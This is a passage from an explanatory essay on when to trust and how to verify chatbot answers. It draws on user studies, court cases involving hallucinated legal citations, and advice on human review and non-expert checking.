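The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 American users. Each participant looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was either right or badly wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, allowed up to 7,400 mg a day, about three times the highest dose in the correct one. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63.

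That difference is too small to help anyone decide whether to rely on a particular answer. But participants were asked for their opinion, not to check the answers, so the result doesn't show what they could have found out with a search engine. The researchers also didn't compare each person's confidence with that person's ratings. Still, the result suggests that finding an answer convincing is a poor reason to say "yes" to the expertise question.

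Some participants also saw a label giving the chatbot's confidence as high or low, which the researchers set regardless of whether the answer was right. In this group, answers labeled high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low confidence averaged 3.62. The label therefore influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right. One of eight users the researchers interviewed separately thought high confidence would mean the chatbot had already double-checked its answer.

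### Who checks, and when

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. The questions were mainly open-ended. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did.

Such figures depend heavily on the sample and the question. In the American survey by Warren and colleagues, only 14 of 1,000 people said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. Some participants who said they verified everything also said they accepted ChatGPT's summaries uncritically.

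Many people already ask something like the truth question. A quarter of the participants in the German-language survey said how much they checked depended on the consequences of an error. One trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong". Another would never trust it on important and complex questions, especially outside their own knowledge, a rule close to the flowchart's path to "unsafe". Others checked only when an answer seemed wrong or strange, which is a poor way to catch hallucinations because they usually look plausible.

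Ryser and colleagues attribute most failures to verify to a lack of expertise, but their evidence is thin. Only 3% of participants explained why they didn't check, and the paper includes two of their explanations. One participant had thought ChatGPT was reputable, and the other trusted that its information came from valid Google sources. Both were mistaken about the tool, regardless of how much they knew about the subject. People with such beliefs may see no reason to consult a flowchart.

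In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check specific claims. They showed 191 adults six true and six false statements in a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Participants marked each statement as correct, incorrect or unsure, and "unsure" earned no credit. Half the statements came with a working link to a relevant page. The rest had a broken link, a link to an irrelevant page or no link.

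Participants also filled in a questionnaire about whether they verify AI output, try to understand how AI works and reflect on its effects. Those who scored one point higher got about 7 percentage points more of the statements right. The advantage was about 10 percentage points for statements without a useful link, but too small to be statistically reliable for statements with one. Lau and colleagues conclude that the more critical users looked for evidence elsewhere, even though the instructions told them they didn't need to. But these users may have known more of the answers already. Questionnaire scores accounted for only 6% of the variation in accuracy, so individuals could not use their score to determine whether they are able to verify something.

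The flowchart includes a question about users' expertise but not about their habits. The University of Windsor's decision tree includes a question about whether the student *will* verify the output, which is closer to what Lau and colleagues measured. However, students may easily promise to check the output and then not do it.

### Lawyers who didn't look

Courts keep finding invented citations in lawyers' work, even though lawyers should find both questions easy. They know how to look up a case, and they are answerable for what they file.

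Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where AI produced hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Charlotin also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it.

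Charlotin is logging fewer cases, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks or so of the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings these cases represent, because lawyers who check their citations properly don't end up in the database.

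The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) describes how one set of false citations got into a claim. A man had challenged the council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision on his case. His barrister, a trainee, cited five cases that don't exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide housing during such a review, although the statute says only that they "may".

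The council's solicitor said he couldn't find the cases. The barrister drafted a reply, which the law centre handling the claim sent under its own name. In it, they dismissed the errors as "cosmetic" and promised, "we will take full responsibility", but did not explain the citations, and they never produced the cases. They had promised almost exactly what the flowchart's responsibility question requires, without doing any of the checking that should go with it. A judge later ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

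It is not certain that AI produced these citations. The barrister denied using it for her research, and the first judge said he could not determine whether she had. She later said she might have taken account of AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. If so, the flowchart would not have helped her, because she didn't know there was AI output to check.

The High Court ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against "authoritative sources", such as the National Archives database of judgments, before using it in their work. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty. This is more precise than the flowchart's question about expertise, because even a knowledgeable lawyer has to open the source. The judges said there was "no shortage" of professional guidance on the risks, and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take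 practical measures. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that they decided against contempt proceedings.

Such cases continued after the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a dispute over $21 million between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented.

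A firm's AI policy does not guarantee that its lawyers will verify AI output. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who used AI to revise a brief and did not verify its citations. When his opponents complained of fabricated quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. According to Brinsa, he headed his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had already adopted rules on AI and trained over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself but did not sanction the firm.

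Scientists make the same mistake. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. They were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams. Authors can check in less than a minute whether a reference exists, so they probably didn't lack the expertise. More likely, they didn't look, or they assumed that a co-author had.

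### Reviewing and rubber-stamping

Tiulkanov distinguished meaningful review from rubber-stamping in automated decisions under the GDPR, and the distinction applies to these cases too. On The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast, where he did not mention the flowchart, he explained that a meaningful reviewer considers context the system missed and may also hear from the person the decision affects. He added that the explanations available for an AI system's output are sometimes only after-the-fact justifications, which don't help anyone who wants to contest the substance.

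By this standard, the law centre in the Haringey case rubber-stamped the barrister's reply. The supervising solicitor approved her draft on condition that "me" and "I" became "we", and his colleague made no other changes. A human wrote that draft, but a busy supervisor could approve a chatbot's letter in the same way and truthfully say that a qualified person had reviewed it.

Tiulkanov also distinguished between reviewing each decision and overseeing the system that makes them. He said the EU's AI Act requires a process for monitoring a high-risk system, stepping in, and deciding not to use it where its use makes no sense, but does not require a human to intervene in every decision. The flowchart includes only the review of individual outputs, since it requires users to verify every word and sentence. That is reasonable for one memo, but a company whose chatbot answers thousands of customers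 a day couldn't check every answer and would need to oversee the system instead.

### What has changed since GPT-3.5

ChatGPT can now search the web and link to its sources, which makes its answers easier to check, but users still have to check them. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. Specialist tools that retrieve legal sources before answering have also made mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, although those tools may have improved since.

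How much users have to check also depends on how often a model guesses instead of answering "I don't know", which the flowchart doesn't take into account. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first gives 12 wrong answers and 8 "I don't know" responses, while the second gives one wrong answer and 19 "I don't know" responses. The second model's user knows which 19 questions to look up elsewhere, but the first model's user has to find 12 errors among 92 confident answers.

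As models get better, it also becomes more likely that the expert is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose a physicist's solution differs from a model's calculation. If the mistake is in the physicist's solution, they will reject a correct answer. With a strong model, a disagreement is a reason to recheck both calculations.

### Checking without expertise

Users can verify some output without understanding it. For example, a proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules. If the proof passes, users can know it is valid without following the argument. But someone must still confirm that it proves the right statement. Lean treats any number divided by zero as zero, so a formula can mean something different from what a mathematician would expect. The person checking needs enough expertise to understand the statement, which may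 be one line long, but not the proof, which may be hundreds of pages long.

Legal citations are similar. The non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools that let anyone check AI's legal work against real court records, as Hicks explains. A tenant with no legal training could have discovered that the five cases in the Haringey claim did not exist. The Delaware brief would have been harder to check, because the cases were real but the lawyer made errors in describing them. A paragraph of AI output can therefore contain one claim that anybody can verify and another that only a specialist can, yet the flowchart allows only one "yes" or "no" answer.

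OpenAI's own advice allows for checks by non-experts. Its *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) tells users to "double-check critical facts with trusted sources" and to open the links that ChatGPT cites. The word "critical" limits checks to facts that matter, roughly as the flowchart's truth question does, but users need only a trusted source, not their own expertise. For important legal, medical or financial decisions, OpenAI tells them to consult a qualified expert or follow their organisation's policies before acting. OpenAI does not ask whether users will take responsibility for errors they miss.

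The parent who wants to know a child's dose would end at "unsafe" on the flowchart, with no guidance on what to do next. Following OpenAI's advice, the same parent would ask a pharmacist.
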